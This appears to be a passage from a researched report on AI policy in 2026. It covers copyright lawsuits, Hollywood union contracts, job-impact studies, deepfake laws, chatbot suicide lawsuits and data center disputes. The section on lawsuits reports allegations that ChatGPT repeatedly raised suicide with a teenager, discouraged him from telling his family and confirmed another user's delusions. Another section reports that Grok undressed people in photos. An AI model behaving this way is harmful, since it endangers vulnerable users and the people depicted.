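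The settlement pays only for books with a registered copyright, a requirement that McKernan and Ortiz had failed to meet. This is one reason the 7 million pirated copies yielded only 482,000 payable titles. Some authors called the sum too small, but the judge replied that they had not been realistic about the risks of a trial. About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), some hoping to win more in their own suits.

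Of the artists' three demands, consent, credit and compensation, the authors obtained only compensation, and only for past piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a used copy of a novel, scans it and trains on it would owe the author nothing. That ruling does not bind other judges, and because of the settlement, no appeals court will review it.

### The position in late 2026

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts 138 copyright suits against AI companies as of 29 August 2026. A few music companies have settled with the song generators Suno and Udio. Most of the important cases are still undecided.

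In the largest of these lawsuits, The New York Times and other publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November they were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. Their best evidence comes from the defendants' own files. According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, Microsoft found that click-through rates to the New York Times and Daily News sites were 83 to 93 percent lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary Bing search. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers. The newspapers' lawyers selected this evidence, and some outside lawyers doubt that it will decide the case.

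The US government has sided with AI developers. In a brief dated 1 September 2026, the Justice Department called AI training "extraordinarily" transformative and cited national security as a reason to allow it. The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* notes that such a brief is only advisory. The New York Times accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators.

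Music publishers are testing the market dilution argument against Anthropic. At a hearing on 21 October, their lawyer told Judge Eumi Lee that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reports that Anthropic replied that the publishers could not identify any specific loss. Lee questioned the publishers' claim of market harm, but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026). On 4 November a California judge dismissed a separate complaint over more than 20,000 songs but gave permission to file a new one.

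### The 2023 strikes

A studio that hires a screenwriter normally owns the copyright in the script, so Hollywood's screenwriters could not have brought the novelists' lawsuit, but they could strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed on 14 July with a strike of 118 days. The two strikes overlapped for more than two months and halted most scripted production in the United States.

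AI was one of several grievances. Both unions also wanted higher pay from streaming services, and the writers wanted a minimum number of people on each writing team. The studios had at first responded to the writers' AI proposals by offering annual meetings about technology. The actors' union accused the studios of proposing to scan background actors for one day's pay and use their likenesses forever, which the studios denied.

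The final contracts contained the following terms on AI. The first three rows concern writers and the others concern actors.

| Subject | What the union won in 2023 | What the studios kept |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and pay | AI text does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or fee | Freedom to hand writers AI text to work from, if they disclose it |
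| Writing with AI | A studio can't require a writer to use AI software | Power to refuse a writer's request to use it |
| Training on scripts | The guild may argue that existing contracts or law forbid it | No ban and no duty to pay |
| Replicas made during a job | The actor's consent to a reasonably specific use, and pay for the days the actor would have worked | Permission to ask for consent at the moment of hiring |
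| Replicas made from old footage | Consent, and a fee that the actor negotiates | No minimum fee; no consent needed for satire, docudrama and similar protected speech |
| Background actors | Consent to scanning; replicas don't count toward the minimum number of people a production must hire | Use of replicas beyond that number |
| Altered performances | Consent to substantial changes | Ordinary editing, and changes that keep to the script |
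| Synthetic performers, whom AI invents without copying a particular actor | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain | Permission to use them |

Most of the clauses regulate how a studio may use AI on a production, not the technology itself. They require consent and pay for the use of an identifiable person's likeness, both of which the visual artists had sought without success. Their weakest point is the timing of consent, because an unknown actor who refuses a scan may lose the part. Actors approved the contract with 78 percent of the vote, a low figure for such a contract, and some opponents cited AI.

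### What later contracts changed

Video game performers struck over AI from July 2024 to June 2025. They won rules on consent and disclosure, and the right to suspend consent during a strike so that employers could not use their replicas to continue production.

Film and television actors secured a similar protection in 2026. Their new four-year contract bars producers from replacing a striking performer with a digital replica and requires an "articulable business reason" for scanning anyone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. It also covers synthetic performers, which became a more pressing threat in 2025 when a company promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood. Producers now state that they do not intend to give a synthetic performer a human role unless it adds "significant additional value".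 The contract does not define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so its effect will depend on how the union and the studios argue the first cases.

The writers' 2026 contract adds much less. It keeps the 2023 terms, and the Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* lists one addition. A company that licenses scripts to train a commercial generative system must now tell the guild in writing, and the guild can then request talks. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) points out that the new requirement does not promise writers any payment.

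Neither union went on strike in 2026. The writers reached a deal in about three weeks, and their priority was a health fund that had lost $122 million over two years. John August, one of their chief negotiators, told the Los Angeles Times that members were relieved to avoid a dispute "in the midst of this contraction". Film and television work had shrunk, partly for reasons unrelated to AI, and a strike puts less pressure on an employer who has less work to offer.

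### Evidence on jobs

Opinion surveys find fear of job loss far outside the arts. The best-known evidence supporting this fear comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of US workers. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, which put software development and customer service near the top. They then compared age groups and occupations within the same firms, so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result.

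Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, relative to young workers in less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses appeared mainly where people used AI to do a task for them, and much less where they used it to help them do it. The researchers' August 2026 update puts employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

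The 19 percent is a gap between groups, and part of such a gap can come from growth in jobs that AI cannot do. In the 2025 version, the number of young workers in exposed occupations did fall, by about 6 percent. The title of the August 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI has caused mass unemployment.

Critics mostly dispute the cause of the gap. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring spree. Both changes would affect junior programmers first. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule out every other change that affected young office workers in those years.

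Other researchers looked at the whole workforce and found little sign of disruption. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution, used the US government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the faster change had begun before the release. The study also compared the occupations of recent graduates with those of somewhat older ones and found no clear break in the trend.

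Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on either in any occupation and ruled out average changes larger than 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work unaided.

The most direct test of whether AI has raised unemployment comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compared the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI with workers whose jobs have no exposure. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed group since late 2022. But workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was only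 just statistically significant.

Their two findings suggest how the Stanford gap can exist without a spike in graduate unemployment. Someone who fails to get a programming job may take work in a shop or return to university, and then does not count as unemployed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent graduates at 5 to 6 percent in 2025, higher than the rate for all workers but lower than after the 2008 financial crisis. Recent graduates had already fallen behind other workers before ChatGPT was released.

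ADP's records are large enough to follow 23-year-old programmers month by month, but its clients are not a random sample of employers. The household survey is representative but reaches few people of that age in any one occupation, so it could miss a real decline. Together, the studies suggest that entry-level hiring has probably slowed and that AI is plausibly part of the cause. They do not support the claim that AI had caused large job losses across the economy by mid-2026.

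Freelance writers and illustrators have stronger grounds for complaint. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers in affected fields with others on the online marketplace Upwork, before and after ChatGPT's release. Writers and editors received 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, and freelancers who worked with images suffered similar losses after image generators were released. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that postings for graphic design and 3D modeling on a large freelance platform fell by 17 percent relative to postings for jobs that need manual skills. These studies cover the first months after the tools' release on individual platforms, where clients can switch to software immediately without dismissing anyone.

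### Why organized trades won terms

The Hollywood unions could stop production of the films and shows that the studios needed. They also bargained with a single opponent, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents all the major studios, so one agreement covered most of the industry. Their contracts expired on known dates, so the studios had to negotiate just as ChatGPT was making AI a public issue.

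Most illustrators and novelists could not have done the same, even if they had agreed on every demand, because they are independent contractors, whom US labor law excludes from the right to bargain collectively. If they jointly set a minimum fee or refused to sell below it, they could break antitrust law, which treats them as competing businesses fixing a price. Their main remaining option was to sue, which required copyright registration, years of waiting and evidence that the companies held.

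Programmers and customer service workers are usually employees and could legally form a union, but few have. About 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. An employer whose workers have no union can introduce AI whenever it likes, and workers who object have to persuade their employer or leave.

When members of the writers' guild voted on the 2026 contract, staff at its western branch had been on strike against the guild, their own employer, for two months. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* lists AI protections among the strikers' demands.

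Even a strong contract protects people only once they have work. It can require a studio to get an actor's consent and pay a fee for a replica, but it can't make the studio produce another series. It does even less for the young workers in the Stanford data, many of whom may have lost out because a firm never advertised the job.

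## Deepfakes, chatbots and harm to children

Complaints on behalf of children became law faster than those of artists or office workers, even though children can't strike and rarely have the means to sue. Sixteen months after fake images of Taylor Swift spread on X, Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. New York and California regulated companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, within a year of the first US lawsuit to blame one for a teenager's death. The evidence for the deepfake laws is much firmer than for the chatbot laws. Hardly anyone denies that a fake nude harms the girl it depicts, but researchers still don't know how often chatbots worsen a vulnerable user's condition.

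### How people make, spread and count sexual deepfakes

A "nudify" app can make a fake nude image of someone from a single ordinary photograph. The software marks the clothed parts of the picture, and an image generator replaces them with a naked body that fits the person's pose and skin tone. The generated body isn't the person's own, but viewers often can't tell. Older face-swapping programs, which put someone's face on a performer in an existing video, required more photographs and more skill.

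Several businesses are usually involved before a deepfake reaches a victim's classmates. A developer publishes an image model, often free to download and modify, and someone else builds an app on it. Customers find the app through app stores, search engines and social media advertisements, then send the images to friends or post them on a platform. Lawmakers can act at any of these points, but acting at only one leaves gaps. Deleting a post doesn't shut down the app, and banning the app doesn't stop someone from running free software at home.

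The usual figures on the prevalence of sexual deepfakes are weak. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), written by a law firm that represents victims, puts downloads of nudify apps at 483 million by April 2026. One person may install several apps, or install one and never use it. The article also cites an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that 1.2 million children were depicted in sexual deepfakes in 2025. UNICEF extrapolated that number from surveys in 11 countries, so it is not a worldwide total or a count of confirmed cases. The firm's claim that 97 percent of all AI-created images are sexual images of women and girls is implausible, given how many people use image generators for other purposes.

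Some statistics about deepfakes change meaning as people repeat them. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* says 98 percent of AI pornography is nonconsensual. A 2023 report by the website Home Security Heroes had used the same number for the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. Surveys of young people are more useful because they ask possible victims directly. In 2025 the child-protection group Thorn, which also sells detection software, found that about one in 17 respondents aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Such surveys miss victims who never learn that an image exists.

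### From school cases to the Take It Down Act

In the autumn of 2023, boys in Almendralejo, Spain, Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, used nudify apps to make fake nude images of their classmates. Schools could discipline the boys but had no power over the platforms. One of the Texas girls, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, waited almost nine months for Snapchat to remove the images, which it did after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

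The Taylor Swift images of January 2024 made many more people aware of the problem. One post drew about 47 million views before X removed it, and the platform then blocked searches for her name for several days. The House of Representatives did not vote that year on the senators' bill to let victims sue. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar instead proposed criminal penalties and a duty on platforms. According to Tech Policy Press, the Senate passed their bill by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House later passed it by 409 votes to 2.

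Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person who knowingly publishes a realistic sexual deepfake of an adult without consent faces up to two years in prison. The prosecutor must also prove that the publication caused harm or was intended to, that the content is not a matter of public concern, and that the victim had not voluntarily exposed in public what it depicts. For a deepfake of a minor, the maximum is three years, and the prosecutor must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The Act also covers real intimate images and threats to publish either kind.

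Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to ask for an image to be removed. They must delete it within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, explains that the duty falls mainly on sites and apps built around users' posts. Email and internet access providers are exempt.

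The analysis also finds two uncertainties that matter for school cases. The Act does not define "publish", so sending a picture to one classmate might not count as publishing. Its criminal section mentions "digital forgeries", but its removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so a platform could argue that it need not remove deepfakes. It probably must, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

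The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The Record lists 15 companies that received letters before the deadline, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X. The FTC then warned 12 nudify companies that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It objected to their lack of a removal process, since the Act does not ban the tools themselves. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows what counts as a reasonable effort to find copies.

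James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He had harassed at least six women with real and fake nudes and put the faces of local boys into abuse videos. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse (K99.1FM, *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment*). Because the Act's maximum sentences are low, his convictions under older laws probably account for most of his term.

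### Grok and the bans on tools

In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in bikinis and underwear. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) observes that the US Act probably would not cover an ordinary swimsuit picture. The Act's requirement to remove images was also still months from taking effect when Grok produced them.

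xAI tightened its rules by mid-January, but Grok was reportedly still undressing real people in April, according to Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026). By then, lawmakers in Minnesota and the EU wanted to stop the tools from making such images in the first place.

| | US Take It Down Act | Minnesota law | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | People who publish images; platforms for users' posts | Operators of websites, apps and software | AI providers, and those who use the systems |
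| Main requirement | Don't publish; remove within 48 hours of a request | Don't let users create realistic nudes from a real person's photograph | Don't sell or use AI to make intimate deepfakes without consent, or any child abuse material |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison for publishing; $53,088 per violation for platforms | $500,000 per violation, plus damages to victims | €35 million, or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover |
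| Applies from | 19 May 2025 for individuals, 19 May 2026 for platforms | 1 August 2026, but suspended on 2 October | 2 December 2026 |

Minnesota's Senate passed the state's ban on AI "nudification" unanimously, and only one member of the House opposed it. xAI sued just before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to object and hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. An appeals court then suspended it on 2 October. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so neither court has settled the free-speech question.

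The EU added its ban through the same Omnibus law that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and providers of general image tools must filter requests and block prohibited ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

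On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban will be harder to enforce against companies outside Europe. Clearview AI, for example, has left its fines unpaid. Critics doubt that every national authority has the legal power to enforce the ban, and some object that a victim must first show she is identifiable in the image.

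### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the app Character.AI, chiefly one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that the app drew her son into an intense sexual and emotional attachment and lacked proper safeguards for minors.

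Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT brought up suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from letting his family find out. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. His parents also claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on self-harm two months before he died, according to Orlins in *Objection*, a newsletter sympathetic to the family.

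OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues he broke its terms of service and had considered suicide since the age of 11. OpenAI also says that he had sought help from people around him who did not respond, that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services more than 100 times. Both sides therefore accept that he confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but they disagree about how its replies affected him. The full chat logs are under seal.

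#### Product or speech

Both families relied on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay when a defective design or missing warning injures someone. A plaintiff who proves a design defect may not have to prove carelessness. But US courts have traditionally refused to treat the ideas in a book, song or game as a product. In the 1980s and 1990s they rejected suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech likewise protected its chatbot's words.

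In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its design determines what it is likely to say.

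Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Like the authors' settlement with Anthropic, the agreement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling. No jury decided whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

OpenAI faced seven more suits in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions. In another case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge let that suit continue in April 2026, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the ruling concerned only whether the suit duplicated one in state court.

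In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose parents say conversations about Stoic philosophy led ChatGPT to present suicide in a harmful way. They told LBCI that he had no history of mental illness (*Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI could not repeat one of the defenses it used against the Raines. It is a separate question whether the prospect of paying damages would also make developers more careful with their most capable models.

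### New rules from companies and states

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, including an alert to parents when a linked teenager's messages suggest acute distress. It also began estimating users' ages so that it could apply stricter settings to minors. It told ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s, then loosened some of its other restrictions on mental-health topics a month later. The companies were under pressure from lawsuits, journalists and regulators at the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

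New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. An operator must have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours of continued use. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026 and adds duties toward users the operator knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for them. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

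Garcia supported the California bill, but reminders would address only part of her complaint, since Character.AI already displayed notices that its characters were not real. The suicide procedures address the alleged failures more directly, although neither state specifies in detail how a chatbot should respond over months of conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have allowed companion chatbots for minors only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a complete ban for teenagers.

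### Whether chatbots cause harm

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one in 20 US adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger for reasons unrelated to the product.

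The largest experiment on heavy chatbot use also does not show whether it makes people lonelier. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT, working with OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025 and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different conversation topics. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, and no group went without a chatbot. People who were becoming lonelier for some other reason may have used it more.

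In a survey of nearly 21,000 US adults that Roy Perlis and colleagues published in January 2026, daily users of generative AI had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than non-users. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first.

Some chatbots help people with mental health problems. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or joined a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half among Therabot users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. Clinicians had helped write Therabot's training material and staff watched for emergencies, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects of entertainment chatbots that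 people use unsupervised.

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND tested general chatbots by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally handled the most and least dangerous questions appropriately but were inconsistent on those in between. The study used single questions, so it did not test for the failure that the families describe, which allegedly developed over months. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

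This research makes it plausible that chatbots have worsened some people's crises, and it shows that safeguards have failed. It does not establish that chatbots raise the suicide rate, or that a chatbot caused the death of Setzer or Raine. Evidence is most limited for teenagers, since nearly all the experiments enrolled adults.

### Why both parties voted for child protection

The Take It Down Act targeted an offense that few would defend and whose victims legislators could meet. Republicans could support it as a measure against pornography, Democrats as a measure against the abuse of women, and both as a way to protect children. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the FTC credited her when enforcement began. States had also been outlawing "revenge porn" for 12 years, so this kind of law was already familiar.

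The bill also required little of the largest companies. Meta and Google, which already removed such images under their own rules, endorsed it. Paying artists for training data or limiting the use of AI in hiring would cost businesses much more. Rules on companion chatbots fall in between, because companies that keep teenagers out lose users. Technology trade groups lobbied against the stricter California bill before Newsom vetoed it. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a ban on AI companions for minors.

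Child safety is even exempt from the industry's campaign against state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those that protect child safety.

### Civil-liberties objections and replies

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete images before investigating. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from claims over the removal, while one that refuses may face FTC enforcement. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest the removal. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, opposed the bill's takedown provision because people could misuse it.

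Supporters reply that a picture can spread through a whole school while a platform decides whether to remove it, and that a removal request must include a signature and a statement of good faith. They can also cite the highest courts of six states, which have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. But the Congressional Research Service notes that those laws had no comparable removal system, so the rulings support the Act's criminal provisions much better than its requirements for platforms.

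Bans on tools raise a different free-speech problem because they apply before anyone has published anything. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it lets Musk pose as a champion of free speech. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports the state's reply that Grok and similar products produced a "staggering amount" of child abuse material. That is a strong reason to regulate, but it doesn't show that the law is worded narrowly enough. The EU's approach partly addresses Masnick's concern, because a provider of a general image tool can comply by installing adequate safeguards.

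With chatbots, the main worry is privacy. A company can't treat minors differently without estimating or checking everyone's age, which may mean collecting identity documents from adults. Alerts to parents could also endanger teenagers whose parents are abusive, or discourage teenagers from confiding in anything at all. Habib's mother argues for alerts. She says ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her after her son asked about ending his life. OpenAI tries to satisfy both sides by limiting its parental alerts to cases of acute distress, but its parental controls work only if the parent and child have linked their accounts.

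## Local opposition to data centers

Residents who object to a data center can often stop it before construction begins because the developer usually needs a local government's permission, whereas parents could sue or lobby only after a chatbot or a deepfake had hurt a child. Residents have used that power against projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although developers have revived some of those projects nearby and won others in court.

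### What a data center needs from its surroundings

Data centers hold the computers that train and run AI models and those that run most other online services. The largest have thousands of servers and often cover more than a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict data centers.

| Need | How the developer meets it | Effect on neighbors |
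|---|---|---|
| Land | A large, cheap site near power lines, often farmland | Loss of open space; fears about property values |
| Power | A grid connection; at full load, a 50-megawatt center uses as much electricity as about 40,000 US homes | New substations and power lines; possibly higher bills |
| Cooling | Fans and chillers, or equipment that evaporates water | A constant hum; demand on the water supply |
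| Backup generation | Diesel generators, which the operator tests regularly | Exhaust and noise |

Evaporating water takes less electricity than running chillers, so a developer that promises to save water may put more strain on the grid.

A data center's effect on air quality depends mostly on how often its generators run. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and its legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that backup generators there ran too rarely to add much to regional pollution. The problem was more serious in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in 2024 before the grid could fully supply it. By spring 2025 the company had brought in about 35 gas turbines without air permits, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The nearest neighborhoods were mostly Black and already had heavy industry. The county health department maintained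 that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year. In July 2025 it approved 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, over the objections of residents and the civil rights group NAACP.

### Electricity bills

Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said that when a utility builds new infrastructure for a data center, the cost "doesn't go to the developer." Utilities often spread the cost of new lines over all their customers. A data center can also raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays for its own connection.

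PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to being available when demand peaks. Customers across the region pay for those commitments, and the price rises when PJM expects demand to outgrow supply. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or 63 percent, to them. From June 2025 the new prices added about $16 to $18 a month to typical household bills in parts of Ohio and Maryland, though data centers caused only part of that increase.

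Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall where demand grew most. Power lines cost about the same whether or not they carry their full load, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share of the cost. This works only while the system has spare capacity, and PJM was running out of it. The comparison also ends before PJM's higher prices took effect.

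Virginia's auditors found that data centers there had so far covered their share of costs. However, they estimated that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. Some states are trying to prevent such increases by charging data centers separately. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) cites a 2025 Oregon law that creates a new rate for customers using more than 20 megawatts.

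### Water

Data centers use little of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day, compared with about 1.5 billion gallons a day for US golf courses. The power plants that supply data centers consumed about 12 times as much water as the data centers themselves, but few of those plants are next to the data centers that residents are protesting.

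The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write an email comes from a 2024 Washington Post article. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated 519 milliliters for a 100-word email. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.26 milliliters, about 2,000 times less. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one includes water used at power plants and concerns an older model, while Google counted only the water its data centers consumed. Even so, the bottle figure greatly overstates the water an ordinary request now uses.

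In a 2025 essay titled "The AI Water Issue Is Fake", the blogger Andy Masley wrote that he could find no community that had lost access to water because of a data center's normal operation. His national comparisons of water use are sound, but a town draws on one river or aquifer, and a single building can take a large share of it. Google's data centers used more than a quarter of all the water consumed in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. The city went to court to keep a newspaper from obtaining the figures.

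In Newton County, Georgia, a Meta data center uses about 500,000 gallons of water a day, roughly a tenth of the county's total. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the county expected a water shortage by 2030 and planned to raise water rates by 33 percent over two years. Meta's share is too small to explain the expected shortage alone, but some developers had applied for up to 6 million gallons a day, more than the whole county was using. Virginia's auditors found that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, but a few use far more. To judge how much water a project will use, residents need to know which cooling system the developer plans to install, and many find out late because local officials have signed confidentiality agreements.

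### How a project gets approved

The order of the steps varies, but a large US project typically goes through the following:

1. The developer chooses a site and checks its zoning, the local rules on what anyone may build there. If they already allow data centers, officials approve the project "by right", without a vote. Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026) reports that Aurora, Illinois, treated data centers as warehouses for years and approved them with no public hearing.
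2. If the zoning does not allow the project, the developer requests a rezoning or a special-use permit. A planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then an elected council or county board votes. Residents have their best chance of stopping the project here.
3. The developer arranges power and water with the utilities. Opponents can contest new power lines, and sometimes the supply contract, before state regulators.
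4. Local or state officials may grant a tax abatement, which reduces the developer's taxes for some years. In Fort Worth, Texas, a councilor withdrew his motion for a tax break after public objections, although the council had already approved the zoning.
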